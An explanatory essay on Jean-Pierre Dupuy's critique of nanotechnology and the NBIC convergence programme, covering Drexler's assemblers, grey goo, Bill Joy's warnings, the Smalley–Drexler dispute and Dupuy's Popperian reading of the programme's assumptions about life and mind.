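# Jean-Pierre Dupuy's critique of nanotechnology and the NBIC convergence

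## What was the NBIC programme, and how did Dupuy come to write about it?

Jean-Pierre Dupuy is a French engineer and philosopher who wrote a series of texts on nanotechnology, the making and use of structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size, between 2004 and about 2008. He also criticised a wider programme, set out in a plan that two US government bodies published in 2002, to merge nanotechnology with biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, the study of how minds acquire and use knowledge. The programme was called NBIC convergence, after the four fields. Dupuy held that its promoters had assumed from the start, without argument, that life and mind are machines. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2004), the latter a philosopher of physics, traced the new ethical problems to assumptions of this kind and tried to make those assumptions explicit.

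Dupuy (2004), writing in the journal *Annales des Mines*, also predicted that the engineer of tomorrow would be a sorcerer's apprentice on purpose. Engineers would try to make things that surprise them and escape their control, an aim he called non-mastery (*non-maîtrise*). The more usual worry is that the makers of a powerful technology will lose control of it through carelessness. Whether Dupuy was right depends a good deal on what the engineers were making and how they were making it.

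### Working at the scale of a nanometre

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide, and the double helix of DNA about two. Matter can behave differently at this size. *Les nanotechnologies* (Dupuy and Roure, 2004) gives the example of semiconductor crystals 2 to 10 nanometres across, whose properties follow from quantum mechanics. Crystals of the same substance glow in different colours depending on their size. Dupuy wrote it with Françoise Roure, a senior French telecommunications official and his other co-author on the subject.

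The usual history of nanotechnology begins with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology in 1959. Feynman saw nothing in the laws of physics against moving matter "atom by atom". He imagined a chemist writing down a substance and a physicist making it by putting each atom where the chemist said. The tools to do this did not exist until the 1980s. Laurent (2010) recounts in *Les politiques des nanotechnologies* that researchers at IBM wrote the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms in 1989.

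By then the American engineer Eric Drexler had turned Feynman's remark into a programme. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described "assemblers", molecule-sized machines that would build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules one at a time. The fear of runaway copying known as grey goo goes back to that book, as does Drexler's quarrel with the chemist Richard Smalley over whether such machines are possible. Dupuy recorded how French physicists' treatment of the book changed. Michel Lannoo, who ran physics and mathematics at the national research agency CNRS, said in 2002 that he had bought twenty-five copies so that everyone in his laboratory would read it. By 2004, French promoters of nanotechnology were expected to laugh at Drexler. Dupuy called this double talk, because scientists present the grandest prospects to funders but make modest claims when asked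 about the risks.

In Laurent's history, the American project came out of government offices, so Dupuy oversimplifies when he credits Drexler with launching it. During the 1990s the National Science Foundation, NASA and the departments of Defense and Energy paid for workshops on nanoparticles, new materials and electronics. These led to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal funding programme. President Clinton announced it on 21 January 2000, again at the California Institute of Technology, with 500 million dollars for 2001. He asked his audience to imagine three advances, none of which requires Drexler's assembler: materials ten times as strong as steel at a fraction of the weight, a device the size of a sugar cube that holds all the information in the Library of Congress, and instruments that find a tumour when it is a few cells across.

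### Top-down, bottom-up, and three kinds of "self"

There are two ways to make something so small. Top-down makers start with a larger piece and cut it, as chip manufacturers do when they etch circuits into silicon. By Dupuy and Roure's figures, memory chips in 2004 had features of 90 nanometres, and the industry planned to reach 32 by 2013. The top-down designer knows at every step what the thing is for. Bottom-up makers begin with molecules and let them join or make them join.

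The phrase covers both "let" and "make", which are very different. Many engineers call a process bottom-up simply because it builds something larger from small parts. Drexler's assemblers would be bottom-up in that sense, even though they would follow a blueprint specifying every atom. Dupuy uses the term more narrowly, for engineering that starts with components that organize themselves and then finds out what the result can do, instead of designing a structure to perform a function fixed in advance. By this definition, a factory that places atoms to order is not bottom-up.

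Three words that writers on nanotechnology often confuse need the same care. Self-assembly means that parts join into a structure without anyone placing them one by one. For example, rings of breakfast cereal floating in a bowl of milk drift together and clump. The result may be fully predictable, and an engineer who uses self-assembly to make a product generally wants it to be.

Self-organization is order or new behaviour that arises from the interaction of a system's parts without being imposed from outside. For example, a jam can form on a crowded motorway without an accident or roadworks because each driver brakes slightly harder than the one in front. No driver intends the jam, and examining a single car would not reveal it. Dupuy's argument about surprise depends on processes like this.

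A self-replicating system makes copies of itself that can in turn make copies, as yeast does in bread dough. The worry is that anything that doubles every hour could soon be everywhere. Dupuy and Grinbaum granted that nobody had built a self-replicating machine and that perhaps nobody ever would, but they did not think their argument depended on one.

A living cell does all three things at once, which may be why people confuse the words. Dupuy and Grinbaum confuse them too. They write of "Drexlerian self-assemblers", although Drexler's machines were notorious because they would copy themselves. As an example of engineers harnessing living matter's capacity for self-organization, they cite a transistor that scientists at the Technion in Israel built in 2003 from carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon. But the Technion team used a strand of DNA as a template to fix where the nanotubes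 would sit. This is self-assembly with an outcome chosen in advance, so it is weak evidence that engineers want to be surprised.

### The American report of 2002

In December 2001 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research, and the Department of Commerce held a workshop on the four fields. The proceedings came out in June 2002 as *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. The editors were Mihail Roco, the engineer who led the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist of religious sects who was an official at the foundation. The volume collects contributions from many people in universities, industry and government, and some are more sober than others.

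"Improving human performance" meant making healthy people more capable as well as repairing injured ones. Nordmann (2004) reprinted three excerpts about this aim in *Converging Technologies*. In the first, fast links between brains and machines would change factory work, control cars and "ensure military superiority", while the ability to control the genetics of humans, animals and crops would benefit everyone. The contributors expected agreement on the ethics to form along the way. The second excerpt is a forecast that wholly new ethical principles might govern matters such as brain implants and the place of robots in society. In the third, a contributor imagines a new sense that would let a reader "gulp" a book and immediately think with its contents. He admits that the work is at a very early stage, and points to implants for the ear and the retina as promising directions.

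Dupuy lists the programme's largest promises: universal material and spiritual well-being, world peace, harmony between people and intelligent machines, an end to language barriers, inexhaustible energy and no more worry about the environment. Humanity might even, according to the report, come to resemble a single brain with its parts spread through society. Dupuy adds that Bainbridge was active in transhumanism, a movement that wants to take humanity beyond its present biology, and that some of its followers hoped to become immortal by copying the contents of their brains into a computer.

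This is a hostile reader's selection, and the money was going elsewhere. Dupuy and Roure themselves warned against mistaking one part of the field for the whole. By their account, 45 per cent of the National Nanotechnology Initiative's research budget went to synthetic nanostructures and 20 per cent to the architecture of systems, against 14 per cent for biological systems at the nanoscale. Miniature electronics was still central to the research. Dupuy's reply, given with Grinbaum, was that the ideas driving a technology have effects of their own, whether or not anybody builds the machines. That is a fair defence of a critique of ideas, but it helps much less with the claim about non-mastery, because finding out what engineers aim at requires looking at their work.

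The report also contains a four-line verse that sums up the division of labour. If the cognitive scientists "can think it", then the nano people "can build it", the bio people "can implement it", and the information technologists "can monitor and control it". In his later essay *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, published online by Metanexus, Dupuy called the verse a sort of haiku and focused on its first line. The cognitive scientists do the thinking, so in his view their picture of the mind underlies the whole programme. The last line, which is about control, deserves as much attention. Anyone who thinks Roco and Bainbridge's contributors wanted to lose control has to infer that wish from something other than the verse's plain meaning.

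### The European answer of 2004

The European Commission read the American report and convened its own group in December 2003. Kristine Bruland, a historian at the University of Oslo, chaired it. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt, wrote up the results, which the group delivered in July 2004. Dupuy and Roure were among the 25 members.

The Americans had named a goal in their title, and the Europeans asked who had chosen it. Nordmann defined converging technologies as ones that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". Nanotechnology gives biologists better probes, biology gives nanotechnologists working molecular motors to study, and computing serves both, but nothing in the four fields determines what that goal should be. It could be "battlefield domination", for example, and a Norwegian researcher had proposed converging technologies for salmon waters that would include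 genomics and economics. The group declined to recommend any one goal. It suggested a process for setting several, and gave as examples programmes on natural language processing, the treatment of obesity and "intelligent dwelling". It wanted engineering *for* the mind rather than *of* the mind, which meant improving the surroundings in which people think and decide without altering their brains. It also asked for European research to be strictly separated from military ambitions.

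Dupuy and Roure later remarked that the group had seen the American aim, rightly or wrongly, as economic competitiveness first, possibly at the expense of people and their rights. The group's report did not bind the Commission, but according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of a later European project, people came to see its approach as the European Union's official one.

In a passage that bears directly on Dupuy, Nordmann wrote that researchers seem able to get genuine novelty out of self-organization only if they relax their control and do not know the new properties in advance, and that unknown properties may bring unknown dangers. To the extent that researchers do set out to produce the unpredictable, he argued, someone must monitor and constrain their work. He then asked philosophers of science to find out how far scientists and engineers actually draw on theories of complexity and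 self-organization, and whether these theories can be technically useful to them. The passage may draw on "Complexity and Uncertainty", a paper Dupuy had given the group. But in July 2004 the group, of which Dupuy was a member, treated as a question for investigation what he had stated without qualification in February, that the coming technoscience aims at non-mastery.

### Dupuy and his texts

Dupuy was an insider in French technology policy. He was a general engineer in the Corps des Mines, the elite state corps from which France draws many of its senior technical officials, and in 2004 he belonged to the government's mining council and the national academy of technologies. He taught philosophy at Stanford and at the École Polytechnique, where Grinbaum also worked. He also had a small part in the American effort. Dupuy and Roure report that one per cent of federal money for nanotechnology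 research had to go to its social and ethical implications, and both of them were collaborating with American researchers in that work.

Before writing about NBIC, Dupuy had written a history of cybernetics, the science of control and communication in machines and living things that took shape in the 1940s. His book, published in French in 1985, was about the Macy conferences, the American meetings where mathematicians, engineers, psychiatrists and anthropologists developed the field. He completely revised it in 1994 and enlarged it again for the English edition of 2000, *The Mechanization of the Mind*. Some of the people in this history were his friends, including Heinz von Foerster, who had been secretary to the conferences, and the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela, who worked in Dupuy's own research institution.

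A main theme of the book is a disagreement between two mathematicians. Norbert Wiener, who gave cybernetics its name, stood for control and design, while John von Neumann stood for complexity and self-organization. The cyberneticians wanted to design a machine that would organize itself, but in Dupuy's judgement they never worked out how a thing could be both designed and autonomous. He found the same contradiction in the American report. He wrote in the Metanexus essay that he "did not have far to look" to uncover the philosophy beneath the programme. He knew the intellectual ancestry of these ideas better than most of the people promoting them, but he may also have read his own thesis about von Neumann into a report on microchips, materials and implants.

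His writings on the subject appeared in this order:

- February 2004: "Pour une évaluation normative du programme nanotechnologique", a call for a normative assessment of the nanotechnology programme, in *Annales des Mines*.
- March 2004: "Complexity and Uncertainty", on a prudent approach to nanotechnology, for a workshop in Brussels on 1 and 2 March. It is part of the European Commission's *Nanotechnologies*, a preliminary analysis of the risks.
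- Winter 2004: "Living with Uncertainty", with Grinbaum, in the philosophy journal *Techné*. The printed pages carry this date, while the web edition has Spring 2005.
- 15 November 2004: *Les nanotechnologies: éthique et prospective industrielle*, the official report with Roure, which ends in thirteen recommendations to the French government.
- 2007: "Some Pitfalls in the Philosophical Foundations of Nanoethics", in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*.
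- About 2008: "Cybernetics Is an Antihumanism". Dupuy dates it himself by mentioning the fiftieth anniversary of Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition*, which came out in 1958. A collection of French philosophy of technology reprinted it in 2018.

Four of the six publications appeared within a single year, and they share a good deal of text. The sorcerer's apprentice appears in the February article, the paper with Grinbaum and the 2008 essay, and the wording is nearly the same in the last two. In the November report, Dupuy and Roure repeat almost verbatim a passage from the February article on following the technology as it develops, and present it as the wish of the European expert group. The number of publications is therefore little evidence of the strength of the case. They amount to one argument, which Dupuy put to mining engineers, risk assessors, philosophers and ministers in turn.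 By 2008 he had added the manufacture of artificial cells to it.

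## What did Bill Joy warn of, and where does Dupuy part from him?

Four years before Dupuy's articles, Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, warned that these technologies might wipe out the human race. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, a magazine that usually celebrated new technology. Markoff (2000), a technology reporter, called Joy "an unlikely prophet" who had departed from his industry's optimism. Dupuy cites Joy as proof that serious scientists were frightened, but disagrees with him about where the danger comes from and what anyone could do about it.

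### Joy's warning

Joy's essay was about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, described it as a challenge to technologists to consider the moral issues of their work. Joy compared the three fields with the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction. To build a nuclear bomb, a government needs uranium or plutonium, closely guarded knowledge and industrial plants that are hard to hide. Joy thought the new technologies would need little besides knowledge, which is easy to copy and might be held by a small group or even one person. He called the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction.

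The other difference is self-replication. A bomb goes off once, but an engineered virus or a machine that can copy itself may keep spreading without its maker. The two differences make each other worse, because easily obtained knowledge increases the number of people who could start a disaster, and self-replication means that a single person is enough to cause one.

Genetic engineering is the strongest of Joy's three cases, since living things already copy themselves and a malicious biologist would only have to make one of them more dangerous. His case against nanotechnology depended on Drexler's assemblers, which nobody had built. He had long thought them a distant prospect, but changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when a physicist told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. He estimated that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the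 personal computers of 2000. This led him to worry that people might come to depend on intelligent robots so heavily that they could not switch them off, or might lose out to them in a competition for resources.

Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He was encouraged by the American decision to give up biological weapons, and he suggested international inspection and an oath for scientists and engineers like the one doctors take. Inspectors would have to look inside private companies, and he saw that this would conflict with trade secrecy. He left largely open which research should stop and who would decide.

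### What doubling does

Joy's greatest fear about nanotechnology was Drexler's self-copying machine. Ball explains in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* that Drexler wanted the machines to copy themselves because it is very hard to put together anything so small. They would pluck atoms from the material around them and assemble these into new machines. The machines would be mostly diamond, which is pure carbon, so anything full of carbon could serve as raw material, including sugar, wood and people.

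In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a replicator of about a billion atoms that places a million atoms per second. It can copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. Each copy also replicates, so the number of machines doubles every round. After ten hours, or 36 rounds, there are 2³⁶ machines, about 69 billion.

If all their atoms are carbon, the 69 billion machines would together weigh only a little over a milligram. Another 30 doublings, which take about eight hours, would multiply that by a billion and bring the total to more than a tonne. About 29 hours from the start, the machines would contain as much carbon as everything alive on Earth, roughly 550 billion tonnes, and before the fortieth hour they would outweigh the planet. Slower copying would only delay this. If each doubling took a hundred times as long, the machines would still match the carbon in all living things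 in about four months.

The sum assumes that every machine always has what it needs, and Drexler himself remarked that the raw material would run out long before the end. Some bacteria double every 20 minutes in good conditions. By the same arithmetic, the descendants of a single bacterium would outweigh the Earth within two days. This hasn't happened in more than three billion years because bacteria run out of food and their waste builds up. Those in the middle of a colony are also surrounded by others, so eventually only the ones at the edge can grow, and the doubling stops. Diamond machines would face the same crowding, although they might have fewer natural enemies.

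The replicators would also give off heat. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who called the grey goo scenario "global ecophagy", calculated in 2000 that replicators slow enough that their heat would go unnoticed would need around twenty months to consume the biosphere, which would leave time to look for them. So the arithmetic is a good reason to fear an unchecked replicator, but chemists and engineers have to judge whether anyone could build one and whether it would go unchecked.

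### The replies

Joy's worries began with a conversation with Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and forecaster, at a conference in 1998. Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real but objected to Joy's remedy. He argued that giving up whole fields would mean giving up the medical treatments they might yield, that only something close to a totalitarian state could enforce it, and that the work would then continue in secret among the least scrupulous people. He accepted narrower bans, for instance on replicators able to survive outside a laboratory. Otherwise he trusted in defences, since programmers had kept computer viruses in check.

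That comparison fails because antivirus companies usually learn of a new virus after it has infected some computers. The world can tolerate that delay with computer viruses, but not with the dangers Joy described. Joy had also considered Drexler's idea of a defensive shield of nanomachines, but he thought the shield might itself attack the living world, much as an immune system can attack the body it is supposed to protect.

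Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, doubted the forecast itself. They recalled that futurists in the 1950s predicted a nuclear generator in every home when even industrial ones were barely past the planning stage. Enthusiasts then predicted the end of the power monopolies and the decline of the corporation, while pessimists expected the apocalypse. In Brown and Duguid's view, both camps looked only at the technology and forgot that society and technology change each other. The spread of genetically modified food had seemed unstoppable, but public resistance had recently slowed it.

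This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the future is already settled. It only partly answers Joy, who wrote his essay to provoke that kind of resistance. It also works better for products than for weapons, because an engineered virus doesn't need the buyers, planning permission or insurance policy that a home reactor does.

### Could anyone build the machine?

Richard Smalley had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In 2001 he argued that no robot arm could assemble things atom by atom, because its fingers would also be made of atoms and so would be too fat to fit around the reaction and too sticky to let go. *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange of open letters between him and Drexler on 1 December 2003, and Dupuy summarised the letters in his paper for the European Commission's workshop.

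Smalley's main point was that chemists do not make atoms react by pushing them together. A reaction depends on what all the neighbouring atoms are doing, and simple robotics cannot control so many at once. Drexler answered that enzymes and ribosomes, which drive a cell's reactions and build its proteins, do precise and reliable chemistry all the time. Smalley agreed but said they can do so only in water. Drexler replied that his machines would work on dry surfaces in a vacuum, where holding a molecule in place can greatly speed up a reaction.

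So Drexler's best evidence, the living cell, supports a machine quite unlike the one he proposed. Cells make wood and bone in water, and no known cell makes diamond. But Smalley had not shown that Drexler's dry machine was impossible. Drexler ended by asking for an independent scientific review. His ally Christine Peterson, who ran the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had asked Congress for one that April.

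The two men also accused each other of doing harm. Smalley said Drexler was scaring children with stories of machines getting out of control. Drexler said the belief that the machines were impossible was holding the United States back, and that failing to develop them in a competitive world would be "equivalent to unilateral disarmament".

Dupuy thought that Drexler had won politically if not scientifically. In November 2003 Congress passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a study of self-replicating machines, as if, Dupuy wrote, nobody doubted they were possible. He was too quick to conclude this, because the same law ordered a study of whether manufacturing by "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, which would have been pointless if Congress had already made up its mind. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reported in 2006 that nobody could yet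 reliably predict what such systems would be able to do.

Dupuy considered the quarrel a red herring. In the workshop paper he wrote that molecular manufacturing is undoubtedly feasible if molecular biology counts as a form of it. He was more interested in the fact that people had come to see the cell as machinery. This does not address Smalley's objection, because Smalley also accepted that cells build things molecule by molecule and still denied that Drexler's robots could. Whether grey goo belongs on a list of dangers depends on whether Smalley was right about the robots.

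Later in 2004 Drexler dropped self-sustaining replicators from his plans but continued to advocate molecular manufacturing. In "Safe exponential manufacturing", published in the journal *Nanotechnology*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that small machines could build larger ones inside a fixed desktop factory. The factory would depend on instructions and special chemicals from outside, so it could not run loose and consume a forest. They thought nobody was likely to make a free-living replicator by accident, because it would be difficult to design and of little use to a manufacturer. They worried more about people misusing the factories on purpose. In his written paper for the March workshop, Dupuy had already quoted Phoenix's warning about weapons as powerful as nuclear bombs but easier to make and use, and about an arms race that might end in war.

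By 2007 Dupuy was writing that Drexler seemed to have changed his mind completely and no longer took seriously the ideas that had made him famous. That goes too far, since Drexler still wanted the factories. His retreat is also awkward for Dupuy, because Drexler responded to the charge that his machines might escape by seeking more control over them, the opposite of non-mastery. He proposed fixing them in place and making them unable to draw fuel or raw materials from their surroundings.

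### Joy as a witness

Dupuy makes little use of Joy's reasoning. In the *Annales des Mines* article, he cites Joy in a footnote, together with *Our Final Hour* (2003) by Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal. The footnote supports his statement that some leading scientists think technoscience has become the main threat to humanity's survival. Technoscience is Dupuy's word for science and engineering treated as a single enterprise.

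Dupuy says more about Joy in a lecture he gave in Poitiers on 28 November 2003, which the European Commission printed in the same volume as his workshop paper. The philosopher Dominique Lecourt had recently classed Dupuy among the "bio-catastrophists", who by Lecourt's account hate science and turn the public against it. Dupuy answered with a list of people who were hard to accuse of that, including Rees, Joy, the atmospheric chemist who was then president of the CNRS, the scientists behind the Doomsday Clock, and President Chirac. He cites Joy here for his eminence. He quotes the title and subtitle of Joy's essay and introduces him as one of America's most brilliant computer scientists and the inventor of the programming language Java, although James Gosling, Joy's colleague at Sun, has the better claim to having invented it. He does not discuss Joy's reasons or his call for relinquishment.

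Dupuy's lecture overstates Rees's pessimism. Dupuy reports that Rees gives humanity one chance in two of surviving the twenty-first century, but Rees estimated that the odds were no better than even for "our present civilisation", which could collapse without the species dying out. As Dupuy relates, the dangers on Rees's list also include the destruction of biodiversity, the disruption of the climate and the spread of nuclear weapons. None of these depends on nanotechnology or on engineers who want to be surprised. The warnings from Rees and Joy are good evidence that informed people were afraid, but they do not support Dupuy's particular account of why.

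A section of the lecture called "Why we need the future" answers Joy's title. In it, Dupuy grants that the future may not need us, but says we need it because it gives meaning to everything we do. He rejects the usual view that the living owe a duty to future generations, since he thinks nobody will ever persuade us to care about the welfare of anonymous people who do not yet exist. He borrows a story from Rees about a man at an astronomy lecture who thinks he has heard that the Sun will vaporise the Earth in six million years, and is relieved when he asks and is told six billion.

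Dupuy thinks that if human beings closed off the future, they would retroactively destroy the meaning of the whole human adventure, including our own past and present. This gives people now alive a reason to care about extinction that does not depend on sympathy for future people. The argument is less useful for deciding how much risk to accept, and it seems unfair to those future people.

Dupuy then dropped Joy from his argument. His English paper for the Brussels workshop does not name Joy, and by 2007 the American technologist he quoted and attacked was Kurzweil.

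### Double talk

Dupuy blames the promoters of nanotechnology for fears like Joy's. He writes that anyone who boasts of fabulous benefits invites critics to make equally inflated claims about the harm. Joy is a good example, since he had taken Drexler and Kurzweil at their word. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which a swarm of tiny machines escapes, then made the danger of runaway replicators famous throughout America.

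At this point, according to Dupuy, the promoters change what they say. His examples of this double talk (*double langage*) come from biology. Scientists say that the genome contains the essence of a living being, but when critics become uneasy, they say that DNA is a molecule like any other and is not even alive. They say that genetically modified crops will end world hunger, but also that the crops are nothing new, because people have practised genetic engineering since the Neolithic. Dupuy found the same ambiguity in the name of a European research network, NanoToLife, short for "Bringing Nanotechnology to Life". The name could mean that the members wanted to get nanotechnology going or to bring it closer to the life sciences, but Dupuy also heard in it an ambition to manufacture life.

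Dupuy's best-known remark on grey goo is part of this complaint. He says the risk can frighten only those who believe the machines are possible, so denying the possibility is enough to dismiss the "pseudo-risk" with a shrug. The remark reads at least partly as a sarcastic account of how promoters get out of a difficulty, because he goes straight on to the French physicists who had admired Drexler and later found it convenient to laugh at him. If it were Dupuy's own opinion, it would be mistaken. Someone who thinks such machines have a one in a thousand chance of working does not believe in them, but still has a reason to worry if they could end life on Earth.

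Dupuy shows that the field as a whole talked in two ways, which is bad enough, but double talk requires the same people to promise and disown the same thing, and he does not show any individual doing that. Smalley told Congress in 1999 that nanotechnology would transform the treatment of cancer, and four years later he told Drexler that his robots were impossible. These positions are consistent, because a chemist can expect better drugs and still dismiss tiny robots. Dupuy comes closest with Michel Lannoo, who had bought Drexler's book for his whole laboratory, but he does not show Lannoo joining in the laughter. He also cites a brochure that counts against the charge, in which the French research ministry praised the "immense" benefits of nanotechnology and also wrote that nobody should hide the risks of self-reproducing systems.

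Others shared his concern about the consequences. In *Nanotech Challenges, Part I*, their introduction to the journal issue that contained Dupuy and Grinbaum's paper, Schummer and Baird (2004) report one contributor's warning that the groups with a stake in nanotechnology, from science-fiction authors to business leaders, could together set off a major backlash against science. Dupuy thought that the promoters also feared a backlash, because they had watched the public turn against genetic engineering. They had responded with "communication" and talk of "acceptability", and he found something indecent in hearing scientists use the vocabulary of advertising.

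### Error, terror and design

Joy thought that nobody was directing the development of technology. He compared it to the atomic bomb, which physicists kept building after Germany, the reason for the project, had surrendered. The work continued under its own momentum, although few of the people involved wanted a catastrophe. Rees's subtitle names terror, error and environmental disaster as the main causes of catastrophe.

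Dupuy asks how science became so dangerous and first rejects an answer he had heard from other philosophers. They said Descartes's dream of making human beings the masters of nature had gone wrong, and that people must now learn to master their mastery. "They have understood nothing," Dupuy replies, because the new technoscience aims at non-mastery. This passage was already in the Poitiers lecture. In the English paper for the European Commission's workshop, he reworked Rees's subtitle without naming him, writing that human beings will lose control of their creations "neither by error nor by terror" but "by design".

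The first half of the line is wrong. Dupuy argues that engineers will seek out processes they cannot control, which is a reason to add design to the list of causes, but he has no reason to remove error and terror. An engineer who hopes a self-organizing system will surprise him may also make a mistake in containing it. A terrorist with an engineered virus, Joy's most plausible case, knows exactly what he wants the virus to do. Dupuy himself had listed the dangers of error and terror in the Poitiers lecture and said that there was "very precise" knowledge about them.

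Dupuy also thinks that the debate pays too much attention to risk of any kind. He defines a risk as a possible harm with some degree of likelihood and a population whose losses one can measure. He argues that the most important effects of the new technologies do not fit this definition. The National Science Foundation promises a change of civilisation, for example, and he thinks nobody can say whether to count that as a gain or a loss. He may be right about a change of civilisation, but Joy was writing about extinction, which would clearly be bad, even though its likelihood is very uncertain.

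Joy and Dupuy disagree most plainly over what to do. In 2002 the ETC Group, which had campaigned against genetically modified crops, went further than Joy and proposed a moratorium on nanotechnology at the Johannesburg summit on sustainable development, which did not adopt it. Dupuy called a moratorium on research naive, and said much the same of laws and regulations in the short term, because any such measure would have to be worldwide and the forces at work would easily overwhelm it. The best he hoped for was to follow the technology closely as it developed. Dupuy and Roure went further and called the development of nanotechnology inevitable. By their figures, governments spent 3.5 billion euros on it in 2003, and the sum was growing by 40 per cent a year.

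Those are strong forces, but biologists had once stopped work they thought dangerous. In 1974 a group of them asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, and laboratories complied until the Asilomar conference set safety rules the next year. Dupuy mentions Asilomar only to say that it gave scientists control of the rules and did not prevent the later public revolt. The suspension was narrow and the field was small, with little money at stake, so the episode is a better precedent for Kurzweil's limited bans than for Joy's relinquishment.

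A restriction does not always have to be worldwide. In the workshop paper, Dupuy accepted that technology and society shape each other, which was also Brown and Duguid's point against Joy. At the time, the European Union had approved no new genetically modified crops since 1998, while American farmers were planting them on a vast scale. The EU's pause covered sales and cultivation but not research, and it ended in May 2004, three months after Dupuy's article appeared.

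## What does the NBIC programme assume about life and mind, according to Dupuy?

Dupuy holds that the promoters of NBIC believed life and mind to be machines before anyone ran an experiment on the question. He calls such beliefs a "metaphysical research programme", the philosopher Karl Popper's term for the untestable assumptions about the world that guide a line of research.

### Popper's term and Dupuy's two propositions

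Popper is best known for holding that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. He also thought that scientists cannot do without ideas that fail this test. The belief that matter consists of tiny indivisible particles, for example, guided natural philosophers for about two thousand years before anyone could check it. Ferrari (2010), in *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*, traces the term to Popper's 1982 book on quantum theory. Popper wrote there that such ideas largely determine which problems scientists attack and which answers satisfy them.

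The label is not an insult, since Popper for a time applied it to Darwin's theory of natural selection, which he admired. Dupuy and Grinbaum add that scientists who deny having any metaphysics only make it invisible, and that the metaphysics they hide is probably bad. As they read Popper, a philosopher should first identify the assumptions and then criticise them by argument, since no experiment can settle whether they are right.

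Popper was writing about rivals within physics, such as determinists and their opponents, so he expected scientists in the same field to disagree about metaphysics. Dupuy makes a much bolder claim by attributing one metaphysical programme to four fields.

In the *Annales des Mines* article, Dupuy summarises the programme in two propositions. The first is that people should naturalise the mind, so that it regains its place in the nature that produced it. The second is that they must do this by making both nature and mind mechanical and artificial.

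To naturalise the mind is to explain thinking as part of the natural world, as biologists explain digestion, without appealing to a soul outside it. Most biologists would accept that. The second proposition is the controversial one, and it doesn't follow from the first. Dupuy uses "machine" to mean a device that processes information by fixed rules, more like a computer than a clock. Someone can believe that the brain does the thinking and still deny that it is a computer.

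Dupuy takes the two propositions from the introduction to his *Mechanization of the Mind*, which predates the American report. He found them in cognitive science and later applied them to NBIC. The assumptions may have passed from cognitive science to NBIC, but he needs separate evidence that they did.

Dupuy and Grinbaum argue that chemists have been rearranging atoms for two centuries, so working at that scale cannot by itself raise new philosophical questions. They conclude that any unity NBIC has must lie in its metaphysics. Ferrari's review supports the point about scale, because almost all matter has structure at the nanoscale, which therefore hardly distinguishes a field. But the argument does not rule out the possibility that the four fields share only a source of funding.

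### From describing life to rebuilding it

Dupuy's favourite example is a passage from *The Spike* (2001) by Damien Broderick, an Australian cultural theorist and science writer. Broderick describes the history of life in terms of software. In his account, "genetic algorithms in planetary numbers" lurched about on land and under the sea for billions of years, copying themselves, mutating and competing through the bodies they manufactured. He calls the resulting living world of today "a colossal quantity of compressed, schematic information".

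A genetic algorithm is a computer technique. To find a good shape for an aircraft wing, for example, an engineer generates hundreds of random shapes, keeps those that do best in a simulation, mixes and alters them, and repeats the process many times. Computer scientists copied this method from evolution, but Broderick describes evolution as if it were an example of a genetic algorithm.

Dupuy compares this with an act by the Swiss clown Grock, who would find his stool too far from his Steinway and strain to push the piano towards the stool. In Dupuy's view, the promoters of NBIC have similarly moved nature towards the mind, by redescribing nature in terms of things that minds make, while saying that they are bringing the mind back to nature.

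Broderick then asks whether systems designed by human minds could "bypass all this Darwinian wandering, and leap straight to design success". In the Metanexus essay, Dupuy enjoys the irony that American scientists had fought for years to keep creationism and "intelligent design" out of schools, and now the promoters of nanotechnology were bringing back the idea of a designer, with humans in the role.

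Dupuy argues that once people accept this picture of life, they soon want to control the machines in it. They first simulate and reproduce them, which is how artificial intelligence and then artificial life began. Then they intervene as engineers, through biotechnology and technologies of the mind.

A common gut bacterium shows how the steps might go. It makes the enzymes that digest milk sugar only when milk sugar is present and glucose is scarce. A biologist can write this as a rule with two conditions, like a line in a computer program, and a programmer can run the rule to predict when the enzymes will appear. A genetic engineer can then put the switch that controls these enzymes in front of another gene, so that the bacterium produces a drug when someone adds the right sugar. François Jacob and Jacques Monod, the French biologists who worked out how the switch operates, wrote in 1961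 that the genome contains a program for making proteins.

Each step makes the next one easier, but people can skip steps. Genetic engineers were joining DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, before the first conference on artificial life in 1987. Farmers had been changing living things for thousands of years without thinking of them as algorithms. Describing one switch as a rule is also far from saying that the whole bacterium is nothing but rules, since a simulated bacterium doesn't digest any sugar.

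Broderick is weak evidence for what the NBIC programme assumes, because he was not running a laboratory and his book came out before the American report. Dupuy defends citing him by arguing that enthusiasts say openly what more cautious people leave unsaid. That may be true, but an enthusiast may also hold views that no one else shares. Broderick also wants to replace evolution's trial and error with designs that work first time, so he does not support Dupuy's claim that engineers want to lose control.

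### Why cognitive science comes first

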